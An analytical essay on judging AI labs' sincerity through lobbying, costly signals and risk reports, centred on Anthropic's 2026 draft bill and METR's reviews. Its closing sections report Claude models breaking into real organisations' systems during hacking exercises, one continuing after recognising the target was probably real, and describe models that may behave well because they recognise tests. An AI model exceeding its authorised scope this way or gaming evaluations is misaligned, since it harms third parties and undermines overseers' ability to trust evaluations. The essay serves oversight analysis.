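Keeping one difficult promise is better evidence of a lab's reliability than keeping ten easy ones, and breaking a difficult one more than cancels the evidence from those ten. A lab can therefore have a long record that gives outsiders almost no evidence about the promises they care about most, because few of those have come due.

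In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The pledges will be easy to keep as long as the evaluators find nothing awkward, so a year of smooth cooperation would be a weak reason to rely on them. Outsiders will learn much more from how a company responds the first time an evaluator wants to publish something that could delay a major release.

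## How should lobbying be weighed against costly acts on the other side?

A lab can rewrite its own promises, which is one reason several labs say they want laws. Their lobbying is therefore a good test of their sincerity, and usually a better one than whether they race other labs.

A lab can defend racing by saying that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, but it can't use that defense to oppose a law that would stop the rivals too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing alone would cost a lab 10 in lost business and reduce the risk of catastrophe by an amount it values at 2. A law that made every lab pause might cost it only 3, because no rival could take its customers, and reduce the risk by an amount it values at 12. This lab would race until the law passed and lobby for it in the meantime. A lab that didn't care about the risk would also race, but it would lobby against the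 law, which would cost it 3 and give it nothing it wants.

A sincere lab may oppose a safety bill because the bill is badly drafted or binds American companies but not Chinese ones, while an insincere lab may support a bill that hurts its competitors more than itself. To judge a lab's sincerity from its lobbying, outsiders therefore need to know which provisions it wanted and whether the reasons it gives explain them.

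### What makes a signal costly

Labs accused of bad lobbying usually point to sacrifices they have made. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained when a sacrifice is informative. In a simple version of his model, able workers produce 2 and other workers produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, and each unit of it takes effort equivalent to losing 0.5 in pay for an able worker and 1 for other workers. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *e* units and 1 to everyone else.

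A less able worker who gets *e* units of education spends *e* and earns 1 more, so she won't bother if *e* is greater than 1. An able worker spends only half of *e*, so she will get it if *e* is less than 2. If employers ask for 1.5 units, only able workers will have them. Education identifies able workers only because it costs them less than it costs others.

The same reasoning applies to a lab that delays a model. Suppose the delay costs 10 in sales, and a sincere lab values the added safety at 6 while an insincere lab doesn't value it at all, so their net costs are 4 and 10. If the delay earns either lab a better reputation worth 7, only the sincere lab will delay. But if the reputation is worth 12, both will delay, and outsiders can't tell which lab is sincere. They also can't tell if a regulator orders the delay, because both labs will obey, or if the lab is short of chips and couldn't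 have served many customers anyway, because the delay might then cost only 3 in sales.

Outsiders can therefore ask how likely an act was if the lab is sincere, and how likely if it isn't. They can also ask what the lab gave up, whether it had another motive, and whether it chose freely, mostly because the answers help them estimate those two likelihoods.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea of costly signals to AI companies and describes four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can accept a sunk cost, which it will never recover, such as sales lost during a delay. It can take on a cost in instalments, for example by turning away a class of customers year after year. It can also accept a reducible cost,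 which it may later earn back, perhaps by building testing tools that end up improving its products.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable. They thought OpenAI had published a careful safety document with GPT-4, but that the earlier rush to release ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so this comparison was more like an admission against interest than a rival's advertising. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about the paper.

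But Anthropic had few customers to lose in 2022, and by 2024 it was advertising that its model raised the industry bar. The early delay is fair evidence about the small company Anthropic was then, but weaker evidence about the much larger company it is now.

### The leaked draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published an Advanced AI Framework calling for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the company said state AI rules should stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was also preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk.

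The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, appeared the next month. It would require developers of the most advanced models to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

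On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists its main terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

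Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Labs could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

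Critics found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest comparison. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

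The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin noted that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same state laws, but Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

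The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, which said, "Regulators should have the ability to update rules as needed". The company gave the good reason that the technology keeps changing.

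Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it overrode so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

The thresholds also drew a lot of criticism. A Chinese commentary, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), observes that no publicly disclosed AI accident would have met them. That alone is a weak objection, since a power to block models is meant for disasters that haven't happened yet. The word "imminent" is more worrying, because by the time everyone agrees a disaster is imminent, blocking the model may not help.

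### The company's explanations

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered a few days later in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out newer ideas such as slowing the pace of development. He said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down.

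He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the thresholds came directly from California law, though it was probably time to look at them again. But California uses those figures to define which risks a company has to assess and report. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when a government may stop a model, which is a much more demanding use.

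Anthropic had a specific reason to fear government power. In June, federal officials had used export controls to force its most advanced models offline. Mowshowitz calls that intervention "terrible" and "ad hoc", even though he wants the government to be able to block models first and argue later. After that, a sincere lab might well want a judge involved, and might want to stop other agencies from acting alone. But the experience doesn't explain why the draft also restrained state courts, or why it required the judge to weigh only the harms of blocking, so those provisions are better evidence that Anthropic was protecting its business.

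In early December, Amodei told a critic on X that he had not read the draft. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the whole statement. He said he had told his team to go ahead because some congressional offices had asked for legislative text and he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious. He called it a quick effort and said that if it had been a real attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He took responsibility for the mistakes of packaging the text to look like a complete bill and making its override of state law too broad.

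If this is true, the draft is weaker evidence about Amodei's own beliefs than it seemed in October, but it is still evidence about the company. Anthropic's case for racing depends on getting governments to act, and its chief executive didn't read the bill it was showing to lawmakers. An outsider might conclude that the company was careless rather than insincere, but carelessness about legislation is also a reason to rely on Anthropic less.

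Amodei also defended sending the decision to a court. He argued that agencies with unlimited power to block a product often become lenient, because nobody forces them to follow a rigorous procedure, while agencies that have to justify themselves to a judge become stricter. He asked critics not to dismiss this as corporate self-interest, and they shouldn't, because anyone can test the argument against the history of other regulators. But the argument supports requiring the department to give its reasons, not a court that gives those reasons no deference and counts only one side's harms.

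### Nine acts against nine

The draft was the last of nine complaints that Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, published in October. He wrote that Anthropic's response to the leak was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine acts from the past year that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety, and he claimed that they "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

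His list, as Mowshowitz summarises it, included backing SB 53, adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying the Mythos model, calling for binding regulation, clashing with the Department of War, supporting export controls, refusing to sell to companies based in China, publishing long safety reports, and giving 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these acts were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

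The table includes four acts from each list. "Sincere" here means the lab wants the safety measures it says it wants, even at some disadvantage to itself. The probabilities are rough guesses. A likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence for sincerity, and one below 1 is evidence against it.

| List | Act | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin's | Deals for $500 billion of computing power | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
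| Calvin's | Heavy spending on speeding up AI research | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Calvin's | A compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Calvin's | The draft bill | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Amodei's | Support for export controls | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Amodei's | Strict biological safeguards | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Amodei's | Backing SB 53 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
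| Amodei's | Holding back Mythos | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |

For the acts on Calvin's list, the useful question is what the lab would have given up by behaving better. Without the computing deals, Anthropic would soon have fallen behind, and its "race to the top" would have ended. Any company that intends to stay at the frontier has to buy chips, so the deals are almost no evidence of why Anthropic wants to be there.

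The spending on faster AI research is stronger evidence, because Anthropic has called such research a danger in itself. Amodei calls the spending ordinary business. Restraint would still have been expensive, and a lab that believes it is the safest has a reason to want the lead. But a lab that feared automated research would probably hold back a little more than one that didn't, and Anthropic chose how much to spend.

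Anthropic explained in 2025 that companies covered by SB 53 would have to honour the commitments in their published frameworks "or face monetary penalties". This gives them a reason to commit to as little as possible in those frameworks. According to Calvin, Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, one which made no commitments about models used only by its own staff. Amodei defended this on grounds of flexibility. Cautious lawyers would advise a sincere company to do the same, so the weaker framework isn't strong evidence of insincerity. Still, if Anthropic planned to follow the stricter policy anyway, it would have lost nothing by writing a stricter framework.

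The draft bill has the lowest ratio of the eight. Anthropic was free to choose what went in it, and nobody outside was supposed to see it. Anthropic could not cite competition as a reason for leaving out standards for evaluators and an even-handed test for the court, because a bill with both would have bound its American rivals just as tightly.

Support for export controls is the weakest evidence on Amodei's side. Keeping advanced chips out of China may well make AI safer, but it also holds back some of Anthropic's competitors, so an insincere lab would have a good reason to support it. The support is still some evidence, because Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls, which suggests that doing so has drawbacks for a lab.

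The biological safeguards are a continuing sacrifice for Anthropic. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals use this strictness to sell their own models. Every lab has a motive to avoid lawsuits over an attack with a weapon its model helped to build, but if Amodei is right about Anthropic's rivals, they settled for looser filters. This example would be much stronger with an outsider's comparison of what each company's models refuse.

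Amodei's account makes supporting SB 53 look like a bigger sacrifice than the company's own announcement does. He stresses that regulation was unpopular and backing it was politically dangerous. Anthropic wrote at the time that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed, so complying required little change from Anthropic, and the burden fell on any competitor that hadn't been following them. The political risk seems real, though. In his December statement, Amodei attributed some of the government's hostility towards Anthropic to its lobbying for state laws.

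Mythos is probably the best item on his list. Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. Until then, according to Constantin, it shared them only with a few partners who defend against cyberattacks. The company chose to delay even though paying customers were waiting, and Amodei says it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead of several months.

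The delay should be discounted a little, because Anthropic's lead meant it lost less by waiting when customers had no better alternative. Sceptics also thought the delay was good publicity, and releasing a tool for breaking into computers could have ruined the company. Only Anthropic knows what it gave up, so outsiders have to take the size of the sacrifice partly on trust.

The stock donation would be a poor substitute for any of these, although it may have been the most expensive act. Its size matters less than whether an insincere lab would also have made it, and a company about to sell shares to the public has reasons to look generous whether or not it fears AI. Giving money away also doesn't make a model safer.

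### Why counting doesn't work

Equal counts, nine against nine and four against four in the table, don't show that the two sides balance, because anyone can lengthen a list by splitting one item into several. Calvin lists both the share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads" and the company's spending on automated research, though these are largely the same activity. Amodei lists export controls separately from his refusal to sell to Chinese companies, though both reflect one view of China.

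If Calvin had listed ten separate computing deals, together they would lower the odds that Anthropic is sincere by only about 19 percent, even if each were independent evidence, which they aren't. The draft bill alone lowers those odds by two thirds.

It is also better to use only the most telling act on each side than to multiply all eight ratios together, because each man chose the acts that helped his case. If an outsider starts with a 0.70 estimate of the chance that Anthropic is sincere, the draft bill alone lowers that estimate to 0.44, while Mythos alone raises it to 0.82. Together they bring it to 0.61.

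She could then check which guess affects her estimate most. If she believes Amodei that the draft was rushed and that he never read it, she might double the probability that a sincere lab would circulate it, from 0.15 to 0.30. Her final estimate then rises from 0.61 to 0.76. If she instead keeps 0.15 for the bill but suspects that Anthropic was short of chips in the spring and would have delayed Mythos anyway, she might lower the ratio for the delay from 2 to 1.2, and her final estimate falls to 0.48. Arguing about those two facts is more useful than adding another item to either list.

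### OpenAI in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento

OpenAI has a longer record of publicly asking for regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. This was a striking request from an executive, but he risked little by making it. Congress had no such bill before it, and the senators liked him for the proposal. Licensing would also have favoured companies that already had lawyers and money, so an insincere lab might have made the same request as a sincere one.

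A month later, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were drafting the EU's AI Act. Some drafts would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk, which brings heavy legal duties. OpenAI argued against this. It wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but that people could use it in risky ways. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views.

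The paper conflicts with Altman's testimony less than critics suggested when they quoted the two together as proof of hypocrisy. Altman asked senators to license models above some level of capability, and GPT-3 was a weak model that few people would now call dangerous. A sincere lab could have written the same paper. The paper counts against OpenAI mainly because the exemption would also have covered the much stronger models the company was about to release, and because OpenAI made its case in private.

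In August 2024, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that such rules should come from the federal government instead of a patchwork of states. Plenty of sincere people disliked the bill, and preferring federal law is a respectable position. If OpenAI holds that position, it should support binding federal rules when it has the chance.

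When the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI's published submission proposed a voluntary partnership between AI developers and the federal government, in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to The Washington Post. That is nearly the opposite of the licensing he had proposed two years earlier.

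OpenAI's submission deserves about the same ratio as Anthropic's draft bill. OpenAI chose freely what to ask for, and a compulsory federal rule would have bound its domestic rivals equally. It had told California to leave regulation to the federal government, then asked for the federal rules to be optional. Anthropic's draft at least made outside evaluation compulsory. On the other hand, OpenAI published its request, and Altman may have changed his mind about licensing over two years as Chinese models improved, though he could have said so more plainly.

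Political spending is harder to attribute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to oppose what it considers harmful AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Costly acts are evidence of sincerity on either side, and someone who spends a fortune to defeat a politician is probably sincere. But Brockman spent his own money, so the spending is much better evidence about him than about OpenAI. The committee also says it wants a national framework, so its opposition to a state law doesn't show that it opposes all AI law. Anthropic has funded the other side, which Amodei mentions in his December statement.

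The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is probably its 2026 decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text, because nobody made it do so. Its pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence, because the incident forced the pause. An outsider who credits Anthropic for Mythos should also credit OpenAI for the figures, and one who accepts pragmatism as an excuse for either company's lobbying should accept it for both.

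### Are compromise drafts only tactics?

Labs' best general defence is pragmatism. Negotiators often ask for less than they want because they would otherwise get nothing, so the text of a bill may show what a lab thinks can pass but little about what it believes.

For example, Amodei says Anthropic concluded in 2024 that the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it, and that all of them hated it. He spent weeks on the bill's text and wrote several alternative versions himself. A LessWrong discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, quotes the resulting proposal to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant punishing companies for catastrophes instead of telling them beforehand how to prevent them. The large companies still opposed the bill. Anthropic then sent a letter of cautious support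 and Amodei phoned the governor, but the governor vetoed it.

He concludes that safety advocates misjudged the politics and helped create the coalition that fought regulation for the next two years. The advocates could answer that a lab proposing weaker rules will always conclude that politics requires them. Neither side can show how a different approach in 2024 would have turned out. Amodei's phone call does count in his favour, since he made it after the compromise had failed, when staying silent would have been easier.

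The defence is less convincing for the October draft. A compromise normally starts from a strong position and gives something up to win votes. Anthropic's draft started out weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which already had sponsors from both parties. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't also restrain regulation, which could explain why the draft would override state laws. Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to explain as a way to win votes.

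The company's explanations are also hard to reconcile. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" when Politico broke the story. By December, Amodei was describing the draft as a hurried text he hadn't read. It could have been a considered proposal or a rough translation that went wrong, but a text Amodei never read is unlikely to have been a carefully judged concession of the kind he made in 2024.

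If a lab defends its position on a bill by saying it reflects only what the lab thinks can pass, its support for a good bill isn't evidence of sincerity either. Anthropic can't count its support for SB 53 as proof of its values and dismiss the October draft as tactics unless it can show that politics explains the draft but not the support.

Outsiders can check that to some extent by looking at what a lab asks for when the politics changes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei published five proposals for binding rules on 30 November, after elections that improved the prospects for regulation, and that they had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. They include compulsory testing, evaluators with access much like an employee's, and a waiting period before a lab uses a much stronger model to build the next one. In his December statement, he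 added that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. This goes well beyond the October draft, and a company that wanted only weak rules would have had little reason to offer it.

So far, though, these are only proposals. Amodei says that Anthropic will support state and federal bills or seek to amend them, depending on how well they match the proposals. The amendments Anthropic requests will be better evidence than the essay, especially if it asks legislators to remove one of its own five proposals from a bill that already has the votes to pass.

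## How much of a lab's assurance can be checked without trusting it?

A lab's assurance that a model is safe enough to release is harder to judge than a leaked bill. Anyone can read the bill and decide whether it is weak, but most of the evidence for the assurance is on the lab's own computers. Still, some labs now publish long arguments for their assurances, and readers can check parts of those arguments without trusting the lab.

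Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a useful example. It covers the company's models as of 15 July. In the chapter on misalignment, the risk that a model might act against its makers' intentions, Anthropic bases its argument on eight numbered claims. Four of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered the right dangers.

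### Four parts of an assurance

Part of a lab's assurance is reasoning that anyone can follow. Anthropic gives four supports for the claim that hidden, severe misalignment is "very unlikely", but says that two of them make it only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are sufficiently independent. But one support is experience with earlier models and another is an assessment of the current ones. If both rely largely on watching models in tests, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would undermine both. Anthropic lists this possibility among its report's limitations. A reader can raise this doubt from the headings alone, and its strength doesn't depend on whether Anthropic has broken promises.

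Other parts are results that outsiders can reproduce. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A lab that lies about this kind of result risks embarrassment if someone else runs the test. But outsiders can rerun tests only on models they can use, and the August report also covers "Model 2", which Anthropic has no plans to release.

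Some information is available only to the lab, such as how it trained a model and what its internal monitoring caught. The August report contains an example. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with them in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. No outsider could have discovered this. Even someone who distrusts Anthropic should believe it, because Anthropic was admitting something that makes it look bad. The admission also makes the strict biological safeguards on Amodei's list of costly acts somewhat less impressive.

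Finally, the lab has to judge what it can leave out. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it hasn't missed an important way for things to go wrong. The company also treats some considerations as out of scope and redacts parts of the public version. Outsiders can't check these judgments by rerunning a test. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't, and says he would request one next time.

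| Part of the assurance | Example | What an outsider can do | How much a record of inconsistency matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Four weaker supports for one strong claim | Check whether the conclusion follows | Not at all |
| Results others can reproduce | What a released model can do | Rerun the test | Very little, unless nobody bothers to rerun it |
| Results only the lab holds | Training methods, monitoring records | Take the lab's word or find someone with access | A lot |
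| Judgments about what to leave out | Redactions, dangers out of scope | Find someone who has seen the full version | Most of all |

Some claims belong in more than one row. For example, Anthropic says its safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. That claim is partly about the company's own conduct, because monitoring works only if people run it and read the alerts.

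The kind of inconsistency matters too. Anthropic's draft bill is evidence of what it wants from Congress, but weak evidence about whether its engineers counted test results correctly. A slanted account of earlier test results would be much stronger evidence. Critics who want to discredit a safety report should therefore look first at the lab's previous safety reports rather than its lobbying.

### What METR found

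In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) was much harsher about the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little chance of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

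METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material, including redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Yet a careful outsider might have made many of the same kinds of criticism. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in its argument it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it fully.

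METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested the model wasn't capable enough and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

This agreement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own routine assurance, because METR had just shown that it was willing to tell Anthropic it was wrong, and it reached the same conclusion using evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's survey. The review is also an example of a bad argument being made for a conclusion that seems to be true. Someone who read only the criticisms might have concluded that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

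The later reviews cover stronger models. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August chapter on misalignment. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but not its underlying data. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

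In November METR published a much deeper investigation of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

This investigation also revealed a difference between the public and private reports that readers of the public one could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private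 report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was misleading even though it may well have been true, just as a shop charging $1.97 can truthfully say its price is under two dollars. Nobody could have caught this by checking the logic or rerunning a test, because the problem was what Anthropic left out.

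### How independent is an evaluator that needs permission?

METR could see the private version only because Anthropic let it. According to Brinsa, from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, scores for unreleased models and time with its researchers, but could refuse any request. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR then had to let Anthropic remove non-public information from its report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

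Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Outsiders can't check how the team reached that estimate. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would hurt Anthropic commercially and might help its rivals to speed up. That is a decent reason, but a lab that sincerely feared a race and a lab guarding its lead would both give it, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. They also leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

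*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Some of its funding has come through a programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its government supervisor.

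Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team was starting to get access much like an employee's. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the lab and not depend on it financially. METR may meet that standard but still fail Gyges's, because a friend can be as hard to criticise as an employer. Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie", since Amodei could simply be overrating METR, but the complaint about access is serious.

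An evaluator's silence should reassure an outsider less if the evaluator is reluctant to report bad news. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator would report a real danger 80 percent of the time, its silence lowers her estimate to about 2 percent. If it would report the danger only 30 percent of the time, its silence lowers her estimate to about 7 percent. So she needs to know how likely METR is to report unwelcome findings.

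METR published its harsh review in May, and Anthropic responded over the following months by giving it more access. The terms for publishing METR's reviews have also improved. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text. In the October review it could veto publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. By November METR had the right to tell readers when a redaction hid something important. This last change matters most, because readers then at least know that something is missing and roughly where. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, so nobody knows what would happen if it disagreed.

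Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in her own name, thinks the labs' safety claims are still "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She thinks evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. A lab would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because outsiders could spot bad work. This is a good standard, and METR's November assessment falls well short of it because of Anthropic's redactions.

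More evaluators would help, especially ones with different social ties. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't depend on Silicon Valley for funding, but it still needs labs to give it models with the safeguards switched off. It had already helped that summer, when Anthropic was trying to explain why Claude had hacked other people's computers.

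### The letter to Congress

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left them connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the system was probably real. An unreleased research model compromised another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was not part of the exercise.

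House Democrats pressed Anthropic and OpenAI about such incidents, The Jerusalem Post reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that the models had the wrong goals.

The models couldn't have reached anybody without the misconfiguration, but it doesn't explain what they did next. Both had access, yet one stopped when it realised where it was and the other kept going. On 4 August, the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. The testers had deliberately switched the internet on, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the count at nine of 43 runs.

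Anthropic's published account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), is quite different from the letter. It attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, where a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

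A member of Congress who read the letter would hardly have guessed that Anthropic saw an alignment problem. A defender could say that the letter is consistent with the post, because Opus was recklessly pursuing the goal Anthropic gave it, which was to win the exercise, so its goals weren't misaligned. That is true in roughly the way that "less than two" was true, but the letter was still misleading. Mowshowitz says the company later walked the letter back, and Amodei counts it among the things that Anthropic could have handled better. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints doesn't date the letter, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic sent it before 31 August and its own investigation later superseded it, or sent it afterwards and told Congress less than it had already told readers of its website.

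In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found it only because they were putting together transcripts to show METR, so involving an outside evaluator helped before METR had evaluated anything. Staff then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as bad.

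A correction should restore more trust when the lab makes it without pressure. Suppose an outsider gives a lab a 0.70 chance of being reliable, and the lab then sends a slanted letter. She thinks a reliable lab would send a letter this slanted with probability 0.15 and an unreliable one with probability 0.40, so her estimate falls to 0.47. If the lab then corrects itself without any pressure, which she thinks a reliable lab would do with probability 0.6 and an unreliable one with probability 0.2, her estimate rises to 0.72. But if outsiders were about to expose the problem anyway, even an unreliable lab would probably have corrected itself. If she puts the probability of a correction in that case at 0.9 for a reliable lab and 0.7 for an unreliable one, her estimate rises to 0.53.

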